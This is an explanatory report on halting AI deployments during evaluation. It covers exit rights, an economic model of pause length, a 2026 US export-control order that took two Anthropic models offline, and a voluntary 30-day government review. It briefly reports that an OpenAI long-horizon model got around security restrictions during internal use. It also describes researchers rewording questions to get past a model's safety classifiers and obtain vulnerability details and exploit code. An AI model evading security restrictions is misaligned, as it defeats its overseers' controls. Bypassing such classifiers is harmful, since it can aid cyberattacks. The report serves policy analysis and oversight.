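# Halting an AI Deployment During Evaluation: Rights, Procedures and Time Limits

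## What it means to halt an AI system during evaluation

A halt is any stop, temporary or permanent, to the testing, release or use of an AI system. Companies that build large AI models test them before release, then open them to staff, then to selected outsiders, and finally to the public. A halt can come at almost any point in this process. A developer may find a dangerous fault, or an outside tester may decide that it has too little time to test the model properly. A government may also intervene. On 12 June 2026, a US order led Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to switch off two of them for all customers, as it announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

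An exit right is a party's freedom to leave an evaluation or release process before it ends. It lets a developer pull a dangerous model before it hurts anyone, but it also lets the developer leave when the results look bad and stay when they look good, a practice known as selective withdrawal. Outsiders may not be able to tell which has happened if the developer withdraws a model without explanation.

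### From internal use to public release

A new model's first users are usually the developer's own employees. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues) says this internal use lasts weeks or months before release. It notes that Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, for at least six weeks before the company announced it. In practice, only the developer can halt a model during this period, because few outsiders know it exists and laws differ on whether they cover internal use.

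*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how OpenAI halted use of a model it had given to some of its staff. The model, designed to work alone for very long stretches, got around security restrictions in ways that the company's tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, added monitoring of whole work sessions and then restored limited access. This is the company's own account, and it checked the new safeguards on only a small set of replayed sessions, but the sequence is a useful example of how to learn from a halt.

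Pre-deployment evaluation, the testing of a model's abilities and safeguards before release, overlaps with internal use. Outside testers often take part, including two government bodies, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and private groups such as METR and Apollo Research. Among other things, they look for jailbreaks, which are ways to get a model to do what its safeguards should block. The developer can cut off testers' access, and testers can stop work, but the developer normally decides whether to stop the release. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists, among the features of twelve companies' policies, self-imposed conditions for halting deployment plans if dangerous abilities appear before the matching protections are ready.

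Staged release follows testing and opens access in steps. Seven developers disclosed their stages to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Google may start with internal testing, then give access to trusted outside testers and later to a small portion of users. It may also phase in countries and languages. Some developers also give early access to partners who can do useful work with it. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mozilla used Mythos Preview to find and repair 271 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser before the public could use the model. A halt at the partner stage is easy because the developer knows every account it has to close.

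Once the public has access to a model, more parties can intervene. Besides the developer, a cloud company whose machines run the model can act, as can a regulator or court with the legal power. A regulator that needs to act quickly may use an interim measure, a temporary order made before its investigation concludes. Intervening is also more disruptive at this stage, because hospitals, banks and software firms may have built the model into their own products.

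### Pause, withdrawal, rollback, recall

A pause is a halt that is meant to end, either when a condition is met or after a set period. A withdrawal removes a system from an evaluation or from the market with no promise of return. In a rollback, the developer replaces a released version with an earlier one, so users keep a working service and lose only the newest changes. The term "recall" comes from consumer goods, where a manufacturer asks owners to return faulty products such as cars or toys. For an AI model that runs on the developer's machines, a recall amounts to a withdrawal because customers have nothing to return.

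Leaving an evaluation and stopping a deployment can each happen without the other. Apollo Research received a first version of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026. It judged that the experiments it needed would take a significant amount of time and gave no formal assessment. Anthropic still released the model on 5 February, as miclchen records from the company's documentation in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. During OpenAI's pause, by contrast, use stopped while testing continued.

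### Hosted models and published weights

How much a halt can achieve depends on where the model's weights are. Weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. The developer of a hosted model keeps the weights on servers it controls, and customers send requests over the internet. The developer can turn the model off for everybody by blocking those requests, which can take minutes.

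An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, compare two OpenAI releases. When a 2025 update to the hosted model GPT-4o made it flatter users excessively, OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not do this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month, because nobody has a reliable way to stop existing copies from running or spreading. Websites that distribute models can delete their listings, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that this deters casual misuse. But a developer cannot push a repair to people who have already downloaded the weights. If someone stole a hosted model's weights, its developer would lose control in the same way.

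Any useful right to halt an open-weight model must therefore be exercised before the weights are published. Casper and colleagues reviewed the technical reports of 16 prominent open-weight models, including GLM-4.5 from the Chinese company Z.AI, and found no mention of staged deployment. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which Z.AI co-wrote, reports that the company released its later GLM-5.3 more slowly, first to vetted security partners for testing, then through hosted access, and finally as open weights. The framework calls for suspending a release that crosses a danger line. If a model turns out to be too dangerous after publication, the framework can offer only "ecosystem-level responses", meaning measures by everyone except the developer, the party that would normally be able to halt the model.

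### Preparing to restrict a released model

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), a report from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, is an early account of how a developer might prepare for a halt. It assumes that testing before release will miss some dangers. Some appear only when a model interacts with real users and other software, and later inventions can make a released model more capable than it was when tested. The report therefore borrows from cybersecurity the idea of an incident plan written in advance.

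Most of the plan by O'Brien and colleagues concerns measures short of switching the model off. A developer can block particular users, cap the number of requests, remove or filter abilities, or forbid certain uses. Shutdown, the fifth category, can mean taking the model off the market, cutting power to the machines that run it, destroying the model and its associated data, or barring its return until an independent review approves. This range of options is useful because a company that can only resort to total shutdown will hesitate to do so. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours in 2016, and Meta withdrew Galactica after three days in 2022. O'Brien and colleagues observe that few products had time to become dependent on either. They expected companies to grow more reluctant to shut models down as customers came to rely on them.

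The process has four parts: preparation, monitoring, execution and recovery. Preparation matters most for halting rights, because that is when the company decides what evidence will trigger a restriction and who may order one. O'Brien and colleagues point to Toyota's Andon cord, which any worker on the line could pull to stop production. In one of their hypothetical scenarios, a model starts hijacking other users' requests while the chief executive is asleep, and the head of the security team shuts it down alone, as the written plan already allows. Customers with safety-critical systems need a fallback, such as an older model or a human operator, and contracts need a clause that permits the interruption.

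The report does not recommend how a company should divide the authority to halt, and it lists the requirements for bringing a model back as a question for future research. It also does not solve the incentive problem it describes, in which a careful company loses customers to a careless one. It applies only to models whose developers control access, and explicitly excludes open-weight models.

### How long a halt should last

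Outside testers often get very little time. According to a compilation that miclchen made with AI help and spot-checked, AISI had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6 and CAISI had a one-week window. The longest documented access among recent models was METR's to GPT-5, which began four weeks before release. Many developers don't disclose durations, so these cases may not be typical. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI suggests at least 20 business days for most serious risks. A week is long enough to run a prepared set of questions, but it is poorly suited to finding faults that emerge only over long unsupervised work, like the ones OpenAI encountered.

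An unlimited review has a different defect, which is that a developer who cannot tell when it will end may avoid it by not submitting the model to a voluntary test or by not building the product. *Regulation with Experimentation* (Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani, 2018) models a firm that pays for tests before launch and a regulator that decides how strong the evidence must be for approval and how bad it must become before the product is withdrawn. If a good product would bring society large benefits that the firm cannot collect, the firm tests too little, and the regulator should be lenient on both counts to keep it experimenting. If those uncollected benefits are small, the regulator should be strict, to discourage weak projects. The model deals with strictness rather than deadlines, but an open-ended wait also discourages entry, so the same reasoning applies.

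A small calculation shows how the length of a pause depends on what happens during it. All the numbers are invented. A hosted model is in public use when a report arrives of a possible serious fault. Let

- p = 0.2, the chance that the fault is real;
- h = $5 million, the harm per day of use if it is real;
- c = $2 million, the cost of each day offline to customers and developer together;
- T = 60 days, the time until a successor replaces the model anyway.

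If nobody investigates during the pause, each day offline avoids p × h, or $1 million, of expected harm and costs $2 million, so the best choice is not to pause. If p rises to 0.5, each day offline produces a net gain of $500,000, so the best choice is to keep the model off for all 60 days. Because the harm avoided and the cost both grow linearly with the length of the pause, a pause of intermediate length without investigation is never the best choice.

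Now let the developer spend the time looking. If the fault exists, t days of testing find it with probability q(t) = 1 − e^(−t/10), which comes to 39% after five days and 86% after twenty. Assume that repair takes no extra time. The pause now also prevents the harm that a discovered fault would have done in the remaining T − t days:

net gain = p·h·t + p·h·(T − t)·q(t) − c·t

The gain peaks at nearly $22 million, at about 11 days. For a fault that is slower to find, the 10 in the exponent becomes 40.

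| Length of pause | No investigation | Fault quick to find | Fault slow to find |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 days | −$5.0m | +$16.6m | +$1.5m |
| 11 days | −$11.0m | +$21.7m | +$0.8m |
| 20 days | −$20.0m | +$14.6m | −$4.3m |
| 30 days | −$30.0m | −$1.5m | −$14.2m |

In the last column, the best pause for a slow fault is surprisingly short, at about six days, and is barely worth having because a full shutdown is such an expensive way to search. If trusted partners keep access, do no appreciable harm with it, and so bring the daily cost down to $1.2 million, the best pause becomes about 20 days and gains nearly $12 million. This is much of the argument for staged release. A developer also has a conflict of interest if it counts its own lost sales in full but only part of the harm to others, because it will then choose a shorter pause than the public would want.

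Landolt and colleagues develop a fuller version for models that can find software vulnerabilities. Defenders get the new model at once, attackers get it W weeks later, and the developer weighs the defenders' gain against a penalty that grows with every week of delay. For Mythos Preview, the best delay they find is 24 weeks with two vulnerabilities and roughly half that with one. I would not rely on either figure, because they chose a delay penalty from the range where the answer is neither zero nor the maximum, and their estimates of what each model can do came from a panel of AI-simulated experts. The mechanism is more reliable than the figures. Defenders gain because they patch software while attackers still have the older model, so a delay that withholds the new model from everyone gives defenders no head start.

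Another question is whether a regulator's decision should be final. Ottaviani and Wickelgren (2024), in *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control*, study activities whose harms emerge only after they begin, when they are costly to undo. They ask when a regulator should commit in advance not to review its decision. A developer would value that commitment for the same reason it values a deadline, but the regulator would give up its chance to act on what it learns from the first months of use.

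### Six questions for every case

Halts of AI systems differ so much in setting that comparing them takes a fixed set of questions.

1. Who may halt? It matters whether one party can act alone or needs another's consent, and whether a tester can stop the release or only its own work.
2. On what grounds? A rule may demand proof of harm, or a test result past a set line, or merely a suspicion.
3. How fast can the halt take effect, counting the time to decide as well as the time to switch off?
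4. For how long? Some halts carry an end date and some a condition for return. Others have neither.
5. With what appeal? The party that loses access may be able to contest the decision before someone other than the person who made it, and the halt may or may not stay in force meanwhile.
6. What becomes public? Without the fact of the halt, the reason for it and any results obtained before it, outsiders cannot tell a safety measure from selective withdrawal.

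## The US order that took Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls, the rules on what American companies may send abroad, to cut off access to two of Anthropic's AI models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes this as the first use of those controls to govern access to an AI model. Fable 5 had been available to the public for three days. It came back on 1 July, before any court had ruled on whether the department had the power to cut off access.

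### Three days on the market

In April, Anthropic had limited its first Mythos model to a small group of partners because of its hacking abilities. Officials were still worried enough to consider export controls when Anthropic let a South Korean telecommunications company use Mythos, but they held off after Anthropic revoked the company's access, according to *Lawmakers demand answers on the administration's Anthropic restrictions* (Duncan, 2026).

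On Tuesday 9 June, Anthropic released a newer model in two forms. Mythos 5 went to a few partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive cybersecurity. Fable 5, which went to everyone, was the same model with much stronger safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) singles out classifiers as a particularly important safeguard. These are smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and block requests or answers that look dangerous, in which case an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic set the classifiers to block many harmless requests too, so that someone who got slightly past them would probably still not reach anything dangerous.

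The US government helped to test Fable 5 before halting it. Anthropic says that US officials, AISI, several private organisations and its own teams spent thousands of hours in the weeks before launch trying to get past the safeguards. None of them found a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities. Anthropic said at launch that people would find narrower jailbreaks. It kept customer data for 30 days to study such attempts, a policy that its customers disliked.

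According to media accounts collected by Fortune (2026), researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's biggest investors, found almost immediately that they could reword a question until Fable 5 gave out information about software vulnerabilities. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly took the matter to the White House.

At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. He told the company that "until further notice" it needed a licence before giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, and he threatened civil and criminal penalties for disobedience. He did not explain why the restriction was necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of Bloomberg's report. Within hours, Anthropic had switched off both models for all users, but its other models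 kept running.

### Why an order about foreigners stopped everyone

US export rules treat anyone who is neither a citizen nor a lawful permanent resident as a foreign person, wherever that person is. This covers a German engineer on a work visa in Texas, and it covered some of Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic could not have complied with the order just by blocking foreign network addresses, the quick way to close an internet service to other countries, because it would have been in breach every time the engineer in Texas logged on.

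To comply more narrowly, Anthropic would have needed to know each user's nationality, which it could not reliably check in real time. Checking was even harder for business customers, many of whom build Claude into their own products and pass on requests from employees and users whom Anthropic never deals with directly. The order also took effect immediately, so the company had no time to build a check.

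Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, suggests that a complete shutdown may also have served a political purpose. It did affect every American customer, although the order was formally about foreigners. But it is hard to see what else Anthropic could safely have done that Friday night. When the government later relaxed the restriction, it avoided the nationality problem by clearing whole organisations, including their foreign employees.

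### The dispute over the jailbreak

Neither side disputes that Amazon's researchers got past a safeguard. They disagree about what the researchers reached.

Anthropic's first statement, on the night of the order, described a technique that "essentially consists of asking the model to read a specific codebase" and fix its flaws. The technique had turned up a small number of minor, already known vulnerabilities. The company's later post added that in one case Fable 5 had also written code demonstrating how to exploit a vulnerability, which is closer to an attack than listing flaws is.

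Anthropic then gave the same problems to other models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models that Anthropic tested on the exploit could reproduce it, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and much weaker model. If this is right, a foreign spy agency without access to Fable 5 could have got the same help from other models, including a Chinese one.

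Rozenshtein summarises the government's side as given by David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI. Sacks said a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had shown that the jailbreak could make a cyberweapon work. He said officials asked Anthropic to fix the fault or withdraw the model, and that when Anthropic refused, the government reluctantly used export controls as a last resort. In his view, the company was putting its consumer product ahead of safety.

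This disagreement is partly about facts and partly about what should justify a halt. Hoefer (2026) distinguishes two standards in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent by Blocking Mythos?* Under an incremental-risk standard, the government steps in only if a model lets an adversary do materially more than existing tools allow. Under a capability-based standard, a dangerous ability is enough, even if many other models share it. Anthropic's comparison with other models is therefore relevant only under the incremental-risk standard.

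Hoefer takes the capability-based standard seriously because a government cannot take back an ability once it has spread, so if it waits for proof of something new, it may act too late. This argument is strongest for published weights. With a hosted model, the government loses control only over the answers given while it waits. A practical drawback of the capability-based standard is that nearly every leading model has some ability an official could call sensitive. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other companies' models with comparable hacking skills, which is hard to justify under either standard.

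The public evidence favors Anthropic's account of the facts, although Anthropic is an interested party and ran the comparison itself. Hoefer mentions a security researcher who saw Amazon's work and called it defensive research, not a "jailbreak", and a group of cybersecurity experts who urged the government to reverse the order. Sacks's claim about a cyberweapon came with no published test results. CAISI, which is part of the Commerce Department, has since tested both the old and the new safeguards, and Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers found them extraordinarily strong. If so, they thought well of safeguards that the Commerce Secretary had treated as inadequate.

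### Nineteen days of negotiation

Anthropic's technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department on Monday 15 June, and talks continued daily. On Friday 26 June, Lutnick sent a second letter allowing Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). The exemption covered those organisations' foreign employees and Anthropic's own. The licence requirement had therefore applied to Anthropic's foreign researchers for two weeks, and some of them may have been best placed to repair the fault.

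The second letter left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place, even though Fable 5 was the version with the strong safeguards. This makes more sense if the decision was about users rather than models, since the government could put a hundred known organisations on a list, but Fable 5 was open to anyone.

On 30 June, the department lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day. Customers who used it through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services waited somewhat longer. S&P Global (2026) describes the reversal as partial, while Anthropic says the controls ended completely. Either way, the government kept some influence over Mythos 5, because Anthropic was still coordinating with officials about which other US and foreign partners could have it.

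To bring Fable 5 back, Anthropic worked with the government while training a new classifier. It blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but it also wrongly blocks ordinary coding and debugging requests more often. If Anthropic is right that the technique exposed only routine defensive work, the classifier did little for security and made the product slightly worse for programmers.

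Anthropic also made promises about future models. It will give government testers earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with their safeguards. It will notify officials quickly of serious jailbreaks, and it will provide staff and computing power for joint research. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it has begun drafting a common scale for how severe a jailbreak is. The draft has four criteria:

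- how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond existing tools;
- how many different kinds of attack it helps with;
- how little effort it takes to turn into a real attack;
- how easily other people could discover it.

Amazon's finding shows why a scale like this would have been useful in June. By Anthropic's account, the finding would score low on the first two criteria, though it might score higher on the third if rewording a question was all it took. A government using the scale could still have decided to act, but it would have had to say which of these properties worried it.

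### What customers and defenders lost

Anthropic said that it had deployed Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people. Older Claude models were still available, which limited the disruption for users who could manage with one. Others had already built on Fable 5. Legion LegalTech, an American legal-technology company, said that the model was integral to building and running its platform and that the company had a contractual right to use it, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5 ban* (2026).

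The loss of Mythos 5 mattered more for security because its users were organisations looking for vulnerabilities in their own software. For two weeks, the order deprived them of the head start over attackers that Landolt and colleagues see as the benefit of a staged release. American organisations on the list then got the model back, but partners in other countries did not. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the sudden removal had weakened the cyber capabilities of US allies. European officials told Semafor they were frustrated at depending on decisions made in Washington.

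Some of the harm may take longer to appear. Fortune suggests that foreign customers might move to models from their own countries, and that OpenAI might hesitate before its next release for fear of a similar order. Evaluation could also suffer. Amazon tested a partner's product and reported a flaw, and a worldwide shutdown followed, so other companies may now hesitate to let a partner test a model or to report a minor finding.

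### The "is informed" letter

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the Commerce Department authority over exports of civilian goods, software and technology that also have military uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the system under the Export Administration Regulations. BIS can add an item to a public control list, which usually takes time, or it can privately notify a single company by letter that a particular export now requires a licence. This notice, known as an "is informed" letter, binds the company immediately, with no public consultation.

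BIS has used such letters fairly often to stop sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that they often precede a public rule. The breadth of Lutnick's letter was new, since it didn't single out any buyer or country.

Lutnick relied on two legal provisions. The first, section 4817(b)(1) of title 50 of the U.S. Code, requires the Commerce Secretary to control exports of emerging technologies that are essential to national security. It expressly allows "interim controls", such as informing a person that a licence is required, which is the form the letter took. But the power covers only technology that the government has already identified under an earlier part of the same section, through a process that involves the Departments of Defense, Energy and State,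 among others, and includes a period for public comment. The Secretary must also consider which countries and which users pose a risk when setting the level of control. The letter imposed the same requirement for Canada as for Russia, which is hard to reconcile with that duty.

The second provision is section 744.22 of the export regulations. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses* allows the bureau to require a licence for specific exports where there is an unacceptable risk that a military intelligence service will end up using the item. The rule covers the services of a limited set of countries, including China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and Venezuela.

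The department's worry was at least plausible. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that press reports of the models' offensive abilities gave the finding of risk some factual basis. The law firm objects that a rule about a few countries' spies had never before been used to require a licence for every foreigner in the world. Commerce could reply that a Chinese agency can open an account through a front company in any country, so only a worldwide rule would close the gap. That would be a reason for strict checks on customers, but a weaker one for cutting off Anthropic's own employees, whom the company already knew.

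### Is a reply from a hosted model an export?

Both provisions apply only if something leaves the country or passes to a foreigner. It is unclear whether Anthropic exports anything when Claude, running on a server in the United States, answers a question from a customer in Toronto. Rozenshtein distinguishes three things the government might have been trying to control.

The weights are the easiest case because they are plainly technology. If Anthropic gives them to a foreign employee in California, the law treats this as a "deemed export" to that employee's home country. Customers never receive the weights, so an order confined to the weights would have restricted some of Anthropic's researchers but not the public.

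The exported technology could also be the model's answers. The regulations define technology to include information necessary to develop or use controlled items. Instructions for a cyberattack might qualify, and answers unquestionably reach the customer. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds two problems with this defense of the June order. First, Lutnick's letter named the models, not any kind of answer, and did not identify the controlled items that the answers would help someone develop. Second, a customer has at most potential access to an answer the model has not yet written, and BIS said in 2016 that potential access to technology does not count as releasing it.

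Lutnick restricted access to the running model. The best argument for treating such access as an export is that it allows distillation. Someone who asks a model enough questions can train a second model on the answers, reproducing much of the first model's ability without obtaining its weights. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this.

The arguments on the other side are stronger. BIS concluded in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over the internet, without receiving the technology or source code behind it, is not an export. The industry has relied on these opinions since, and Mayer Brown notes that they were still on the bureau's website at the time of the order. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to bring remote access under export law, which would have been unnecessary if the law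 already covered it. Distillation also resembles an older practice, in which an engineer laboriously works backwards from a finished program to something like its source code. The rules on deemed exports nevertheless cover only the source code, not the finished program. If the possibility of reverse engineering does not make a program controlled technology, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make a chat with Claude controlled technology.

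Even if access were an export, two exceptions might apply. The regulations exempt software a company has already distributed widely. US sanctions law also exempts "informational materials", a category meant for things like books and films, from government control. Harvard Law Review treats this protection as a limit that export law lacks. But under section 4817, the Secretary may not use that section against anything the sanctions law exempts, so the protection may apply to one of the two provisions Lutnick relied on. Nobody has yet tested in court whether a model's answers are informational materials.

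Before the text of the letter became public, Rozenshtein called the legal framework plausible on its face. The published text makes the framework look weaker, because Lutnick chose the broadest of the three targets, which also has the least support in past practice.

### Notice, reasons and a way to appeal

Anthropic had no formal notice before the letter arrived on a Friday evening, and the order applied at once. It is disputed whether the company had informal notice. Sacks says officials had already asked it to repair or withdraw the model, and Politico reported that Amodei resisted requests to pull Fable 5 voluntarily (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Anthropic complained on 12 June that it had received only verbal evidence. If Sacks is right, the company turned down a chance to act first, and the order looks less abrupt. But outsiders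 can check little about a request made by telephone. On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick when officials first raised their concern, through what channel, and whether they had shown Anthropic the facts. Their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Members of Congress, 2026), also asked for the technical evaluations behind the decision.

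Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who heads BIS, gave the fullest official account of the reasons for the order a month later. He appeared before the House Foreign Affairs Committee on 14 July to ask for a larger budget. *FY27 BIS Budget* (Kessler, 2026), his prepared remarks, does not mention Anthropic, but members questioned him about the order. According to S&P Global's report, he would neither confirm nor deny that Jassy had contacted the White House. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he said, but on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". When asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said that this was CAISI's job.

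Kessler also said that no other department had reviewed the letter or needed to. The Departments of State, Defense and Energy review applications for export licences, but BIS does not necessarily consult them before sending an "is informed" letter. Section 744.22 supports him, since it lets BIS inform a company by individual notice and mentions no other department. But his answer does not address section 4817, under which several departments are supposed to identify the technology before anyone controls it. Perversely, BIS could stop the models alone, but an application from Anthropic to resume would have gone to three more departments.

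The order had no end date or review date. In his second letter, Lutnick reserved the right to change the list of approved organisations at any time, so a company on the list could not count on still having Mythos 5 the following month. Section 4817 calls such controls "interim" but sets no limit on how long they may last.

Anthropic had two formal ways to contest the order, and neither was promising. It could apply for a licence, as Lutnick's letter explained, but under the regulations officials start from a presumption of refusal for licences of this type. It could also go to court, but federal law exempts export controls from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, including the sections that let people ask a judge to overturn arbitrary agency decisions. A challenger therefore has to make a harder argument, for instance that the department acted outside its legal powers altogether.

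Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued in federal court in Washington on 23 June. It asked the judge to cancel the order and signalled that it would seek an injunction against enforcement (The Next Web, 2026). It argued that Lutnick had exceeded his authority under export law and that Fable 5 and its answers were protected informational materials. The controls were lifted a week later. *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* reported on 7 July that Legion had voluntarily dropped the case (Sawicki, 2026). *Legion Legaltech v. United States* therefore produced no ruling on whether access to a model is an export, and the government can make that claim again. A halt of under three weeks can easily end before a court reaches the merits, even though that is a long time for a business that depends on the model.

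The first letter also left out what Anthropic had to do to get its models back. The four House members asked for the criteria, the timetable and the name of whoever would decide. The parties settled the terms in private. One term was repairing the reported fault, which is a reasonable condition for ending a pause. Anthropic also committed to working with the government on standards and future releases, which goes well beyond the fault in Fable 5. A halt without stated conditions gives the government bargaining power over matters unrelated to the original danger. It was easy to suspect the government of using the halt this way, because Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court over a blacklisting that followed its refusal to allow some military uses of Claude. The Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, publicly celebrated the June order.

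The government's defenders can point to its speed. Commerce spokesman Benno Kass stressed that the department had dealt with its concerns in two weeks, and a full public process would have taken far longer just to begin. Had the jailbreak been as dangerous as Sacks said, an immediate stop would have been right. But Lutnick could have stopped the models that Friday and still given Anthropic written reasons within days, an expiry date unless he renewed the order, and a test that the repaired safeguards had to pass.

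Anthropic does not object to such a power in principle. Its statement of 12 June said that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". In an essay days earlier, Amodei had proposed a similar power that could be used only after outside assessors found the risk unacceptable, with legal safeguards against political favouritism. Kessler told the committee that he expected more rules on releases. For now, he pointed to the president's voluntary framework of June, adding that companies know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they stay out of it. Unless Congress passes a law closer to Amodei's proposal, the main tool BIS has is another private letter.

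## GPT-5.6 and the voluntary thirty-day US review

Ten days before the Commerce Department's order took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline, President Trump signed an order creating a milder, voluntary way for the government to examine new AI models. Developers could let federal officials test their most capable models for up to 30 days before other organisations got access to them.

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June 2026. At the US government's request, it first released the model to a small group of approved customers, then to the public on 9 July. No law obliged OpenAI to agree, but it is much less clear that the company could safely have refused, two weeks after officials had forced a competitor's best models off the market.

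### What the order provides

Executive Order 14409, which the Federal Register published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), is mostly about protecting computer networks. Section 3, on the release of new models, gave federal agencies 60 days to produce a secret test and a voluntary framework.

The test is a "classified benchmarking process" that measures how good a model is at hacking. A model that scores above a certain threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence agency, makes this designation after consulting other officials. Only cyber abilities count, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon would not be designated if it was poor at hacking.

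The framework gives developers three options. They can ask the government whether a model still in development is covered. If it is, they can give the government access for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to "other trusted partners". They can also work with officials to choose those partners, who get the model early to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The 30 days therefore cover only the time before the partners get the model. The order sets no limit on the time between the partners' access and general release, so a developer could complete the government's tests on schedule and still have no launch date.

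The order also gives officials no power to refuse a release. It provides for testing but not for a pass-or-fail decision, and it lists no grounds on which the government could ask a developer to delay. Under Section 3(c), nothing in the section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

That clause only stops agencies from treating section 3 as a source of licensing power; section 5 leaves their other legal powers intact. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article from the Center for American Progress, a think tank that opposes much of the administration's policy, calls the June shutdown a stark contradiction of the order. It was a political contradiction but not a legal one, because Lutnick relied on export law, which the order did not change. Under section 5, the order also creates no rights that anyone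 can enforce against the government, so a developer could not rely on it in court if officials kept testing for 40 days.

### From 90 days to 30

Earlier drafts of the order gave the government 90 days for its review. According to Jenner & Block's *New AI Executive Order*, Trump called off a first signing ceremony after technology executives had assembled at the White House. The version he signed on 2 June cut the period to 30 days.

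Industry representatives had argued that the longer timeline would slow product releases, according to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*. Leading developers were releasing new frontier models every few weeks or months, so they had reason to worry that after a 90-day wait, a model might reach its first customers when its successor was nearly ready. Developers who stayed out of the review would also gain three months on those who joined.

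Testers may need more than thirty days. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, warns that the review could leave gaps if it is too short to identify the risks. A month might be too short to find faults that appear only when the model works unsupervised for long periods, or to fix any that testers find.

Thirty days is far longer than the week or less that government testers had with Claude Opus 4.6, and about the same as the EU's suggested minimum. But the US order sets 30 days as a maximum, so a developer could offer three and still comply. If testers found a serious fault on day 29, the order would give them no way to ask for more time.

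### The agreements CAISI already had

The government was testing unreleased models well before June. OpenAI and Anthropic had signed agreements in 2024 with the body that is now CAISI. In spring 2026, Google, Microsoft and Elon Musk's company xAI signed too, and OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated their terms to match the administration's AI policy, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments, some of them on unreleased models. It tests for biological and chemical weapons risks as well as hacking.

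These agreements give CAISI access but no power to halt a release. They have little legal foundation, since Congress has never passed a law establishing CAISI. The Congressional Research Service notes that the earlier agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic also did not provide for public transparency about the tests.

The June order changed the basis of the review, though the testing itself may be much the same. The order does not mention CAISI. It lets the NSA's director decide which models are covered, and the Commerce Department, CAISI's parent, is only consulted. It also involves the government in choosing a developer's first customers. Semafor reported in August that people expected the finished framework to mirror the evaluations already under way.

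### How GPT-5.6 reached the public

OpenAI showed officials its plans and the new models' abilities before the launch. "At their request, we are starting with a limited preview," the company wrote on 26 June, as quoted by the Center for American Progress. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" on social media and said that OpenAI was working towards general availability as fast as it could. The company also said that this kind of arrangement should not become the long-term default.

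During the preview, the government approved customers case by case and CAISI ran further tests. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI for a broad launch, and OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public the next day.

| Stage | What the order provides | What happened with GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Government access | Up to 30 days | OpenAI showed officials its plans and the models' abilities before launch |
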